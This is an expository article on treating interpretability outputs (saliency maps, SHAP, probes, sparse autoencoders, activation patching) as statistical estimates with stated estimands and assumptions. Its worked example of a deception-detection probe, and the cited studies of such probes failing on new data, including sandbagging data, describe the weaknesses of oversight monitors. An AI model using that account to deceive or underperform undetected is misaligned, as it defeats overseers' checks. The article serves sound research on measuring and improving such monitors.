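# Interpretability results as statistical estimates: what saliency maps, probes and attributions measure, and which oversight questions they can answer

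## What interpretability methods output, and what an estimand is

Interpretability research studies how a trained machine-learning model gets from its input to its output. This is difficult because no engineer writes the rules that a neural network follows. The network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets by repeated correction on data. An input passes through a stack of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations. The last layer gives the output, such as a score for each class of image or a probability for each possible next word. Anyone with access to the network can print all of these numbers, but there are too many to make sense of by reading.

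Interpretability methods reduce these numbers to something a person can take in, such as a heat map over an image or a diagram of a few components. An *interpretability output* is whatever a method returns about a model. People use these outputs to help answer other questions. For example, before a hospital lets doctors use a classifier of chest X-rays, it may need to know whether the classifier relies on a watermark in the corner of the image. This is a *downstream question*, which someone needs answered to make a decision and can state without mentioning any method. An *oversight question* is a downstream question whose answer is needed by someone who has to check whether an AI system is safe to train, deploy or keep running. Whether an output helps answer a particular question depends on what the method computes.

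### Scores for the parts of an input

*Feature attribution* methods, the oldest interpretability methods in wide use, give each feature of an input a score meant to express how much it contributed to the model's output. A feature here is a pixel, a word or a column in a table. The scores for an image form a heat map called a *saliency map*.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, derived a simple version for image classifiers. They started from a model whose score for class $c$ is linear in the pixels, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$. In such a model the size of each weight tells us how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives

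$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

The saliency map shows the absolute value of $w$ at each pixel or, for a colour image, the largest absolute value across the colour channels. The method takes a network, an image and a class, and returns one non-negative number per pixel, using a single backward pass through the network. The number measures how strongly the class score would respond to a tiny change in that pixel. Textbooks often describe it more loosely. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) says the network is "looking at" a pixel with a large gradient, a natural metaphor that implies more than the derivative measures. The same book explains Grad-CAM, a popular related method that uses a late layer of the network. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each channel of that layer to get a weight for the channel, adds up the weighted channels and keeps the positive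 part. The resulting map is coarser and less noisy.

A gradient can be zero even for a variable that the output depends on. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a one-variable network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is therefore zero, and a saliency map gives $x$ a score of zero although it is the network's only variable.

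Their remedy, *Integrated Gradients*, needs one more ingredient: a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input $x$ and adds up the gradients on the way. For feature $i$ of a model $F$,

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

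In the one-variable example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the integral is $1/2$. Multiplying by the factor in front, which is 2, gives an attribution of 1, equal to the change in the output. In general, the attributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations were enough.

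*SHAP*, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows from game theory. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing the winnings of a team among its players. SHAP treats the features as players and the model's output as the winnings. Suppose we reveal the features of an input one at a time and record how much each revelation changes the output we expect. The change depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all orders. With $d$ features and $N$ the set of them,

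$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\Big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\Big], \qquad v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

Here $v(S)$ is the model's average output over inputs that share the revealed values $x_S$. SHAP scores are also complete, meaning that they sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output. Computing $v(S)$ exactly is hard, so Lundberg and Lee offer shortcuts. One of them assumes that the features are statistically independent and fills in the hidden ones from the data, ignoring the revealed ones.

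Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree even on a simple function, although both appear to measure "importance". The function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline $(0,0)$ and the input $(1,3)$. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole change to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is always the smaller number along the straight path between them. Shapley values with the same baseline give each variable one half, because whichever variable moves second produces the entire rise. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective".

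In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) write every attribution method as a function $\Phi(f, \mu, x)$ of a model $f$, a baseline distribution $\mu$ and an input $x$. The plain gradient does not depend on $\mu$. Integrated Gradients usually puts all of $\mu$ on one point, and SHAP usually sets it to the training data. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Someone always has to decide what a feature's absence means, what to compare against or which path to follow, and the heat map alone does not show what they decided.

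### Outputs from inside the network

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a label from a model's internal activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used the linear form, $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the vector of activations at one layer and training adjusts only $W$ and $b$. They compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. Probing takes labelled activations and returns a trained classifier and its accuracy or error on held-out examples. In ResNet-50, an image network, the probes' validation error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block they measured. They took this drop as a sign that the classes become easier to separate with depth, and it is direct evidence of that.

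A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained on the activations of the network being studied. Unlike a probe, it does not require the researcher to choose a label in advance. One half turns an activation vector $a$ into a usually much longer vector $h$ in which nearly all entries are zero, and the other half rebuilds an approximation $\hat a$ from $h$. A common training objective is to minimise $\lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert h\rVert_1$, where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises non-zero entries. Each entry of $h$ corresponds to a direction in activation space. Researchers call these directions features, the same word used for the pixels and words in the previous methods. To label a feature, they typically have a language model read the passages on which its entry is large and write a description. The output is a long list of directions with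 descriptions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that good reconstruction shows that such a list describes the activations well, but not that it is the only list that would.

Other methods change the network's activations and measure the effect. A deliberate change to an input or an internal activation is an *intervention*. In *activation patching*, a researcher runs a language model on one prompt ("The capital of France is"), stores a component's activations, then runs the model on a second prompt ("The capital of Italy is") and overwrites that component's activations with the stored ones. If the probability of "Paris" rises sharply, the component affected the answer. *Ablation* overwrites the activations with zeros or an average value instead. Both methods output a number for each component, which is the change in some measure of behaviour, usually averaged over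 a set of prompts. A *circuit* is a small set of components, with the connections among them, that researchers propose carries out a particular task. The usual evidence is that ablating the set changes behaviour on the task.

A *steering vector* $v$ is a direction that a researcher adds to the activations while the model runs, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. One common way to compute $v$ is to take the average activation on prompts the model refuses and subtract the average on prompts it complies with. The output is the vector and the effect of adding it, such as how much more often the model refuses.

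### Estimand, estimator, estimate

In statistics, the *estimand* is the exact quantity that would answer a question if it could be computed without error. The *estimator* is the procedure that approximates it from finite data, and the *estimate* is the value the procedure returns. In an opinion poll, the estimand might be the share of all voters who support a proposal. The estimator would then be the share of supporters among 1,000 randomly chosen voters, and the estimate might be 52%.

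The word "estimand" gained its current importance in drug trials. Trial analysts had often started by choosing their usual method of analysis, and readers had to infer from it which treatment effect the trial was meant to measure. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators agree on common guidelines, set out to reverse that order in a 2019 supplement to its statistical guideline E9. Under this supplement, *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (E9(R1)), planners start with the trial's objective, then define the estimand, and only then choose an estimator.

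Suppose some patients in a trial start taking an additional medicine halfway through. "The effect of the drug" could then mean how patients fare under the new drug whatever else they take, or how they would have fared had the additional medicine not been available. The two effects may differ, and estimating each requires different data. ICH also asks researchers to state key assumptions explicitly and to run further analyses that test how far the result depends on them. If researchers can't properly examine that dependence, the combination of estimand and method might not be acceptable for decision making under the guideline.

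The idea reached sociology two years later, in *What Is Your Estimand?* by Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021). They say they make only one point, that every quantitative study must be able to answer the question in their title. (The first author is Ian Lundberg, not the Scott Lundberg of SHAP.) They distinguish a theoretical estimand, which states the target in terms that exist outside any statistical model, from an empirical estimand, which can be estimated from data. The empirical estimand is informative about the theoretical one only under certain assumptions.

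An assumption of that sort is an *identifying assumption*, a condition that must hold for the available evidence to determine the estimand. An estimand is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it uniquely. Joshi and colleagues give an example of one that is not identifiable. Suppose that activations at some layer predict very well whether a language model will refuse a request, and we want to know how the refusal rate would change if someone overwrote those activations. The layer may cause the refusal. But an earlier layer may encode something else that affects both the activations and the refusal, in which case overwriting the activations might change nothing. Both explanations fit the observations, and more observations of the same kind would not show which is correct. An intervention could, as could an assumption that rules out the common cause. Sometimes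 evidence can only narrow the answer to a set of equivalents, as when a method can recover a list of features but not their order or scale.

Even when an estimand is identifiable, estimates of it can be wrong because of variance or bias. *Variance* measures how much the estimate would scatter if we repeated the whole procedure on fresh samples. *Bias* is the gap between the average of those repeated estimates and the estimand. More data reduces variance but may not reduce bias. For example, suppose a model returns $x_1$, and a second feature $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the data, where both average 0. For the input $(1,1)$, the SHAP formula gives each feature one half, because knowing $x_2$ is enough to know $x_1$. The shortcut that assumes the features are independent gives 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$, however many samples it uses, so it is a badly biased estimator of the SHAP value. But someone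 who wanted to know which variable the model's formula contains would prefer the shortcut's answer, and would have done better to choose a different estimand.

A *95% confidence interval* expresses variance as a range. Over many repeated samples, the procedure that produces it would yield ranges that contain the estimand 95% of the time. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) lists the inference that a particular range contains the estimand with 95% probability among the common misreadings of statistics. Some outputs have no sampling error. A gradient at one image, for example, is an exact calculation, so the only doubt is whether the derivative was the right thing to compute.

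### A probe that is right on 180 of 200 passages

Suppose a team wants to catch a language model when it writes something deceptive. The team trains a linear probe on the model's activations over passages labelled honest or deceptive, then tests the probe on 200 passages that it held back. The probe is right on 180. Its accuracy is $\hat p = 180/200 = 0.90$. The standard error, which is the square root of the estimated variance, is

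$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{200}} \approx 0.021,$$

and 1.96 standard errors on either side give a 95% interval of about 0.86 to 0.94.

The estimand behind this number is the probability that this probe correctly classifies a new passage from the same source as the 200. The number is a good estimate of that probability if the labels are right, the team did not tune the probe on the test passages, and the passages are independent draws. The last assumption is easy to break. If the 200 passages came from 20 stories, with ten passages from each, and the probe tended to be right or wrong on a whole story at once, the sample would behave more like 20 observations than 200. If the probe always got either every passage in a story right or every one wrong, the margin would grow from 0.04 to about 0.13.

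The 200 passages contain no evidence on whether the model represents its own deception and acts on it, which the team would probably also like to conclude. The probe only received copies of the activations, and its accuracy would be the same if no later layer used the direction it found. A layer can also contain information that training did not put there. Alain and Bengio placed probes in an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and the random layers alone reduced the probes' test error from 8% to 2%. An untrained copy can serve as a *null model*, a comparison system known to lack the structure under test. The team's conclusion concerns a different estimand, the average change in the model's behaviour when someone alters the probed direction, and estimating it takes an intervention or a strong assumption. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which a probe reached high accuracy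 but steering along the same direction did not reliably change behaviour.

The interval also doesn't cover other text. Applying a conclusion to data or a model other than the one it was measured on is called *transport*, and it requires the further assumption that whatever the probe relies on works the same way in the new setting. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) measured what happens when this assumption fails. They trained deception probes on role-playing scenarios, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested them on three other datasets. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random deceptive example a higher score than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing. The probes scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about insider trading, and 0.606 on one about sandbagging, where a model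 deliberately underperforms. Probes trained on the target datasets scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the activations did contain the information needed to detect deception, but the direction the original probes had learned did not carry over.

"Deceptive text" may not be a single population. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single universal probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, whereas matching probes to specific types of deception improved it by 0.108. The larger figure is somewhat inflated because they chose the matches after seeing the results, but their experiments on synthetic data suggest that it is achievable when the type of deception is known beforehand.

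A change in the mix of passages can make most of the probe's flags wrong, even if each kind of passage stays the same. Suppose 100 of the 200 test passages were deceptive and the probe was right on 90 of each kind. If it then monitored 100,000 passages of which only 100 were deceptive, it would flag 90 of those, along with 9,990 honest ones. Accuracy would still be 0.90, but fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Testing on 2,000 passages instead of 200 would narrow the original interval to roughly 0.89 to 0.91, but it would not help with any of these problems.

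### The proposal

Some researchers argue that interpretability should follow E9(R1), with anyone who reports an output naming the question it is meant to answer, the estimand that would answer it, the assumptions that connect the estimand to the evidence, and the uncertainty that remains. They differ on what kind of statistics interpretability is. Bordt and colleagues treat explanations as descriptive statistics of a function, Joshi and colleagues and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treat findings as causal inferences, and others would measure an explanation by the decisions it improves. They share much the same complaint, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls a mismatch between estimand and claim. In its example, researchers use a probe to show that a concept is decodable and report that the network computes it. Sarpong and Commey have turned a similar demand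 into a ten-item checklist for feature attributions, which runs from the choice of baseline to random seeds and variance estimates. The team with the deception probe would have to write something like this: "We asked how often the probe is right on new passages from this source. The answer is 0.90, with an interval of 0.86 to 0.94, if the passages are independent and the labels are correct. We have not estimated whether the model uses what the probe finds, or how the probe does on any other text."

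## The view that explanations are descriptive statistics of a function

Statisticians summarize a data set that is too large to read with a few numbers, such as a mean and a median. Explanation methods summarize a function that is too complicated to read in much the same way. Bordt and colleagues argue that explainable machine learning is applied statistics, with learned functions in place of data sets. Most of their argument concerns *post-hoc* methods, which researchers apply to a model after training, but they think it extends to the whole field.

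### Statistics of a function

They define a statistic of a function as a map

$$(f,\mathcal{D},x)\ \mapsto\ F(f,\mathcal{D},x)=(s_1,\dots,s_k).$$

On this view, an explanation is a statistic that takes a function $f$ (the model), a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over inputs and a data point $x$, and returns $k$ numbers. A particular statistic may not use all three arguments.

| Statistic | Uses $\mathcal{D}$? | Uses $x$? | Returns |
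|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation error (average loss on new examples) | yes | no | one number |
| Demographic parity gap (difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions) | yes | no | one number |
| SHAP | yes | yes | one number per feature |
| Counterfactual explanation (the closest input with a different prediction) | no | yes | another input |
| Grad-CAM | no | yes | a coarse heat map |

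The definition doesn't fit every case as written. Generalisation error depends on the correct labels, so $\mathcal{D}$ has to cover inputs and labels jointly. *Statistics without Interpretation* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2024), an earlier version of the argument, defines it that way. Grad-CAM needs a bigger change. It uses a late layer of the network, and two networks can compute the same function with different layers, so $f$ alone does not determine the map. Bordt and colleagues handle such methods in a footnote by letting $F$ take the network's parameters instead of the function.

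Almost anything qualifies as a statistic under this definition, including a map that returns the model's output multiplied by seven. Bordt and von Luxburg therefore recommend assuming that a statistic is useless for interpretation until someone shows otherwise. Anyone who calls a statistic an "explanation" is claiming that it is useful. If someone disputes that claim, its defender should name the questions the statistic answers.

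### When a statistic has an interpretation

Bordt and colleagues say that a statistic *has an interpretation* if it formalises an intuitive concept and the relationship between the two is clear. An intuitive concept is one that people use before they have any theory of it, so nobody can strictly prove that a formula captures it. But philosophers have studied arguments that come close to a proof, and the paper describes two.

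An argument by *convergence* supports a formal definition of a concept by showing that several attempts to formalise the concept are equivalent. The standard example is computability. In the 1930s, logicians tried to define precisely which functions a person could calculate by following a fixed procedure. Turing machines, the lambda calculus and general recursive functions look very different, but they define exactly the same set of functions. It is unlikely that all three missed the intuitive concept in the same way.

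An argument by *derivation* starts from properties that any formalisation ought to have and shows that only one formalism has them all. For example, suppose that we measure degrees of belief with real numbers, that these numbers agree with logic wherever we are certain, and that any two valid ways of working out a degree of belief give the same number. Cox's theorem shows that, under some technical conditions and up to a change of scale, such numbers must follow the rules of probability.

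Some statistics of functions have a clear interpretation. If the generalisation error is low, the model will probably label a new example correctly. A counterfactual explanation describes what would need to change to get a different prediction. According to the paper, *anchors* also have a clear interpretation. These are rules, such as "income above $40,000 and no missed payments", that pick out a region where most inputs get the same prediction as $x$.

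Feature attribution methods are all meant to show which features were important for a prediction, but they often give very different answers for the same prediction, so they cannot all be formalising the same concept. Bordt and colleagues call this divergence. The disagreement between Integrated Gradients and Shapley values over $\min(x_1,x_2)$ is a small example.

Defenders of SHAP could cite Lundberg and Lee's proof that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties they consider desirable. But Integrated Gradients also has an axiomatic justification, and its axioms lead to a different method. Bordt and von Luxburg had already asked which questions we can answer by knowing that a statistic satisfies the Shapley axioms. The conditions from which Cox derived the rules of probability are plausible demands on a degree of belief, but it is much less obvious that our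 ordinary notion of importance requires, for example, that a feature's score for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each.

Still, divergence shows only that the methods do not share one concept, and each might formalise a different one. Biecek and Samek (2024) argue in *Explain to Question not to Justify* that attribution methods measure slightly different things, such as sensitivity or interaction, so an analyst should use several of them to examine a model. A gradient has a precise meaning, the effect of a tiny change in the input, but someone who asks which pixels mattered probably had a different question in mind.

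### Lessons from p-values

A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, assuming that the null hypothesis (typically, that there is no effect) is true. Researchers often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Suppose scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 describe real effects, and detect 80 of those effects. With a threshold of 0.05, they will also get about 45 positive results from the 900 cases with no effect. The null hypothesis is then true for about 45 of the 125 positive results, or 36%, although all of them have p-values below 0.05.

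Bordt and colleagues argue that if trained scientists misread p-values, which have a clear interpretation, we should expect worse misreadings of statistics that lack one. They cite many published examples, such as people taking a zero attribution to mean that a feature is irrelevant. The comparison also suggests a limit to their remedy, because people still misread p-values despite their long-agreed interpretation.

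They mainly recommend asking which specific questions someone can answer with a model, rather than debating whether it is interpretable. In a *generalised additive model*, for example, the prediction is a sum of curves, one for each feature. A doctor can see from the curves whether the model rates patients with pneumonia as high-risk, but not whether it would discriminate against a disadvantaged group in deployment. They think no single statistic is likely to capture a concept as broad as trust.

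Bordt and colleagues complain that papers on new methods rarely discuss interpretation, but they offer no count. A later position paper, *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), provides one, using a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. According to the model's answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 11% contained a formal definition of an explainability objective. These percentages are uncertain because the model's answers matched the researchers' own in 88% of a sample of only 25, which gives a 95% interval of about 70% to 96%. The gap is large enough, though, that papers proposing a new method probably do outnumber those formally defining an objective.

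Biecek and Samek would resist requiring researchers to state in advance what question each method answers. They distinguish explanations for end users, which are meant to support trust or legal rights, from explanations for developers who want to explore and debug a model, and they argue that researchers neglect the developers. Developers often look for problems that nobody has thought of yet. The two positions can be at least partly combined, because a saliency map needs no precise interpretation if the developer follows it with a statistic that has one. For example, a map might make a developer suspect that an X-ray classifier relies on a watermark, and the developer can then measure how much accuracy falls when the watermark is removed.

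#### Measuring fairness directly

Fairness measures are also statistics of functions, and they usually have an interpretation. Bordt and colleagues therefore advise anyone who wants to know whether a classifier is fair to compute a fairness measure rather than infer the answer from an explanation. Explanations might still help a developer find out why a classifier is unfair.

Ghidini (2024), in *Statistics and explainability*, suggests a test that goes the other way. Ghidini defines the importance of a variable $X_j$ as an expected difference,

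$$I_f(X_j)=\mathbb{E}\big[d\big(s_f(X_j),\,s_f(\tilde X_j)\big)\big],$$

where $s_f$ summarises the model's output, $\tilde X_j$ is a perturbed version of the variable (for example, with its values shuffled) and $d$ measures the difference. To assess fairness, an analyst would test whether the importance of a sensitive attribute such as gender is zero.

Suppose a lender's model approves everyone above a certain income and ignores gender, and that 60% of men and 40% of women earn enough. The importance of gender is zero, but the demographic parity gap is 20 percentage points. Ghidini's test would correctly show that the model does not use gender, which may be what a particular law requires, but it would miss the gap. Ghidini calls such tests naive and limited, a starting point for better ones. Measuring fairness directly still requires someone to choose a measure, and Bordt and von Luxburg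 note that the usual fairness measures generally cannot all indicate fairness at once.

#### Benchmarks and expertise

Bordt and colleagues doubt that benchmark data sets can establish what an explanation means. Economists use both the mean and the median to describe incomes, and they know the limitations of each. Nobody would test the two on a set of representative income distributions to see which interprets them better. Benchmarks can measure properties of an explanation method, but what an explanation means depends on how the method's output relates to a human concept.

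Ghidini is far more optimistic than Bordt and colleagues, and proposes scoring explanation methods on simulated data where the true explanation is known, which would make human studies unnecessary. The two positions are largely compatible, because a simulation can show whether an estimator gets close to $I_f(X_j)$, whereas Bordt and colleagues ask whether anyone should want to know that value. Ghidini concedes that statistics cannot supply an explanation's purpose.

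Ghidini does, however, fill a gap in the definition of Bordt and colleagues. Their $F$ takes the true distribution $\mathcal{D}$, so its value is an estimand (statisticians would more often call it a parameter) and has no sampling error. In practice the analyst has $n$ data points and must estimate that value, for instance with an average. Ghidini points out that standard theorems show when the estimate converges to the true value, and that the *bootstrap*, which repeats the calculation on many resampled versions of the data, gives a confidence interval.

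The 2024 version of the argument also gave experiments a larger role. Bordt and von Luxburg compared an opaque explanation method to a biomarker, such as a protein in the blood that predicts a disease for reasons nobody fully understands. They thought rigorous experiments alone could, in principle, establish what such a statistic is good for. The 2025 paper touches on this idea only in a footnote. The earlier position seems easier to defend, as long as nobody extends the results to cases unlike those tested. If a heat map reliably exposed watermarks in controlled trials, a hospital could reasonably use it to look for them.

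Bordt and colleagues expect most explanations to help mainly experts, just as students need training before they can use p-values properly. Moshkovitz and colleagues focus on the people who receive an explanation, and want every method to specify what it explains and to whom. They surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explainability methods. Of these, 26 said the methods had helped at least moderately, but 15 said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. The sample is small and possibly skewed towards enthusiasts, but it suggests that experience with the methods is not enough to judge explanations when the methods lack a clear standard of correctness.

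### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Bordt and colleagues devote only a few paragraphs to methods for studying a network's internals, but they think the analogy with statistics is even closer there, because these methods literally do statistics on a data set of activations. A post-hoc method applies the same statistic to every function, whereas a researcher who studies a network's internals usually has one fixed function and searches for a statistic that reveals something about it. The researcher must still ask what someone can learn from the chosen statistic, just as with a post-hoc method.

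They suggest that a probe's result has a clear meaning when its label is something people already understand, such as whether a passage is deceptive. The entries of a sparse autoencoder are harder to interpret, because someone has to argue afterwards that a direction corresponds to a concept.

### Whether the word "statistic" adds anything

A sceptic could argue that most of the advice doesn't depend on calling explanations statistics. ICH called for clear questions in drug trials without using a theory of functionals. The shared definition has the modest benefit of making it natural to compare an explanation with a fairness measure.

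The formal definition is more useful for asking which functions would produce the same explanation. If very different functions would, then the explanation reveals little about the one we have. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, a group that includes Bordt and von Luxburg, turned this idea into theorems. They start with a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that the model might be, given what the user already knows. Seeing the prediction at $x_0$ and then the explanation $\mathcal{E}$ narrows the class in two steps:

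$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal{F}: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\},\qquad \mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}:\mathcal{E}(g,x_0)=\mathcal{E}(f,x_0)\}.$$

The explanation is *informative* if, with positive probability over a random sample of inputs, the functions in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ can label the sample in fewer ways than those in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$.

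If the user knows only that the model is differentiable, its gradient at $x_0$ is uninformative. A differentiable function can have that gradient at $x_0$, bend sharply just beyond it and produce any labels on the sampled points. The gradient becomes informative if the user also knows a bound on how steep and how curved the function can be. Similarly, SHAP and anchors are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for shallow ones. To learn from these explanations, the user needs an identifying assumption about the model, which the explanations provide no way to check.

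Counterfactuals have the same problem, although Bordt and colleagues had presented them as a success. Practical search algorithms return an input with a different prediction but do not guarantee that it is the closest one, and for an arbitrary differentiable function this is also uninformative. A counterfactual answers a clear question, but the answer may not apply to any other input.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account and tells her to increase the balance to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year for two years. Her plan assumes that the model would still approve her at 34, and she would naturally expect a balance above $14,000 to qualify too. With a complicated model, either assumption could be false even though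 the original counterfactual is correct.

Their proposed remedy is a card on which the provider of the explanation states how far it holds. On one card, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, the provider advises an applicant to raise their savings to 100 DM. The provider adds that any larger amount would also work, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, and warns that changing jobs might change the decision. The provider must prove these guarantees mathematically before writing them down. This puts the burden on the provider, whereas the 2025 paper held that people could interpret counterfactuals without specialised knowledge and otherwise relied on users to have expertise.

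### Claims about interventions

Researchers who treat interpretability as causal inference have a different objection. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts the descriptive view for observational queries, but points out that many claims in the field are interventional. For example, the claim that a component implements a step of a computation is a claim about what would happen if someone changed the component. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about probes, arguing that describing an association better would not make it a causal effect.

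The objection applies to changes in the world, but not to changes in the model's input. Changing the input and running the model again evaluates $f$ at another point, which counterfactual explanations already do. But if the loan applicant takes a second job to raise her balance, her other circumstances may change as well, and $f$ contains no information about that. Bordt and colleagues themselves list inferring real-world causes from explanations among the common errors.

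The two camps differ mainly over claims about components. Since two networks can compute the same $f$ with different parts, no statistic that depends only on $f$ and the data can show which part does what. The footnote about parameters suggests a way around this limit. If $F$ may depend on the network's internals, the average change in output when a researcher ablates a component is also a statistic. But to compute it, the researcher has to choose what replaces the original activations. Each choice defines a legitimate statistic, the results can differ, and the descriptive view gives no reason to prefer one.

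## The view that interpretability findings are causal inferences

Because so many interpretability claims are about the effects of changing a component, three groups of researchers argue that the field should borrow from causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with such claims. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo, Portet and Peyrard give a general definition of what an explanation has to do. Joshi and colleagues sort claims by the kind of evidence they need. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether published papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. (Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out, component by component, how a network computes its output.)

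### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues report that they put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. They then used a standard analysis to test each voxel, a small block of the scanned volume, for a difference in signal between the photographs and rest. At a threshold of $p < 0.001$, they found a cluster of active voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column.

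That threshold is strict for a single test, but a typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so about 130 should pass by chance. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at lenient settings. All the major software packages offered such corrections, but about a quarter of the relevant studies in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 did not use one.

Méloux and colleagues use "dead salmon" for a failure in which a researcher runs a complete analysis on a system known to lack the relevant mechanism and still gets an explanation. Their example is BERT, an older language model, with random weights in place of the trained ones. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for correlations between its activations and whether a sentence was positive. Some correlations passed the usual threshold of 0.05. They had deliberately left out the correction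 for multiple tests, which they expect would remove these correlations. They also call for null models, because the correction would not help with a probe that scores well above chance on a trained network but at least as well on a random one.

### Four ways for a finding to go wrong

They distinguish four problems that are often all called fragility. *Estimation error* comes from limited data, random seeds or uncorrected multiple tests, as with the salmon. *Misspecification* means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly, as when a researcher looks for a single direction for a concept but the network uses several. *Non-identifiability* means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The fourth is a *mismatch between estimand and claim*, such as reporting a probe's accuracy as evidence of what the model uses.

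The four problems need different remedies. More data reduces estimation error but not non-identifiability, which Méloux and colleagues consider the deepest problem. They trace it to two sources. *Underspecification*, where the data are consistent with many explanations, mostly affects attributions, probes and sparse autoencoders. Researchers can reduce it by allowing only simpler explanations. *Overdetermination*, where several parts of a network could each produce the behaviour alone, mostly affects ablation and patching, and reducing it requires a wider variety of interventions.

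Méloux and colleagues call non-identifiability the common root cause of the field's failures, but their main examples don't show this. The salmon was a case of estimation error, and by their own account the random BERT combines estimation error with a mismatch. Their argument about non-identifiability depends mainly on studies that found several incompatible circuits for the same behaviour.

### An explanation as a set of answers

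In their framework, an explanation is a simpler model that stands in for the network and answers questions about it. Let $\mathfrak{C}$ be the network together with the distribution of inputs that produces the behaviour of interest. A *query* $q$ is any well-defined question about $\mathfrak{C}$, such as how often the model would refuse if someone set a certain activation to zero. The correct answer is $q(\mathfrak{C})$, and the answer that explanation $e$ gives is $S_e(q)$. A researcher defines an *interpretability task* by choosing a distribution $\mu$ over queries, a class $\mathcal{E}$ of admissible explanations and a measure $D$ of the error in an answer. The risk of an explanation is its average error,

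$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\,S_e(q)\big)\big].$$

The target is the explanation in $\mathcal{E}$ with the lowest risk. If even that risk is high, the class is misspecified. If several explanations share the lowest risk and differ in ways the researcher has not declared harmless, the task is not identifiable. The researcher should then report the whole set instead of picking one.

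Probe accuracy is a special case. Each query is about the label that goes with a passage's activations and involves no intervention. The set $\mathcal{E}$ contains the linear classifiers, and $D$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk $L_\mu(e)$ is then the probe's error rate, so its accuracy is $1 - L_\mu(e)$. For the deception probe that was right on 180 of 200 passages, the estimated risk is 0.10.

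The *faithfulness* of a circuit is another special case. Here $\mathcal{E}$ contains subsets of the network's components and connections. The researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and compares the output with that of the full network, often using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\mathfrak{C}}(Y\mid x)\,\|\,P_{e}(Y\mid x)\big)\big].$$

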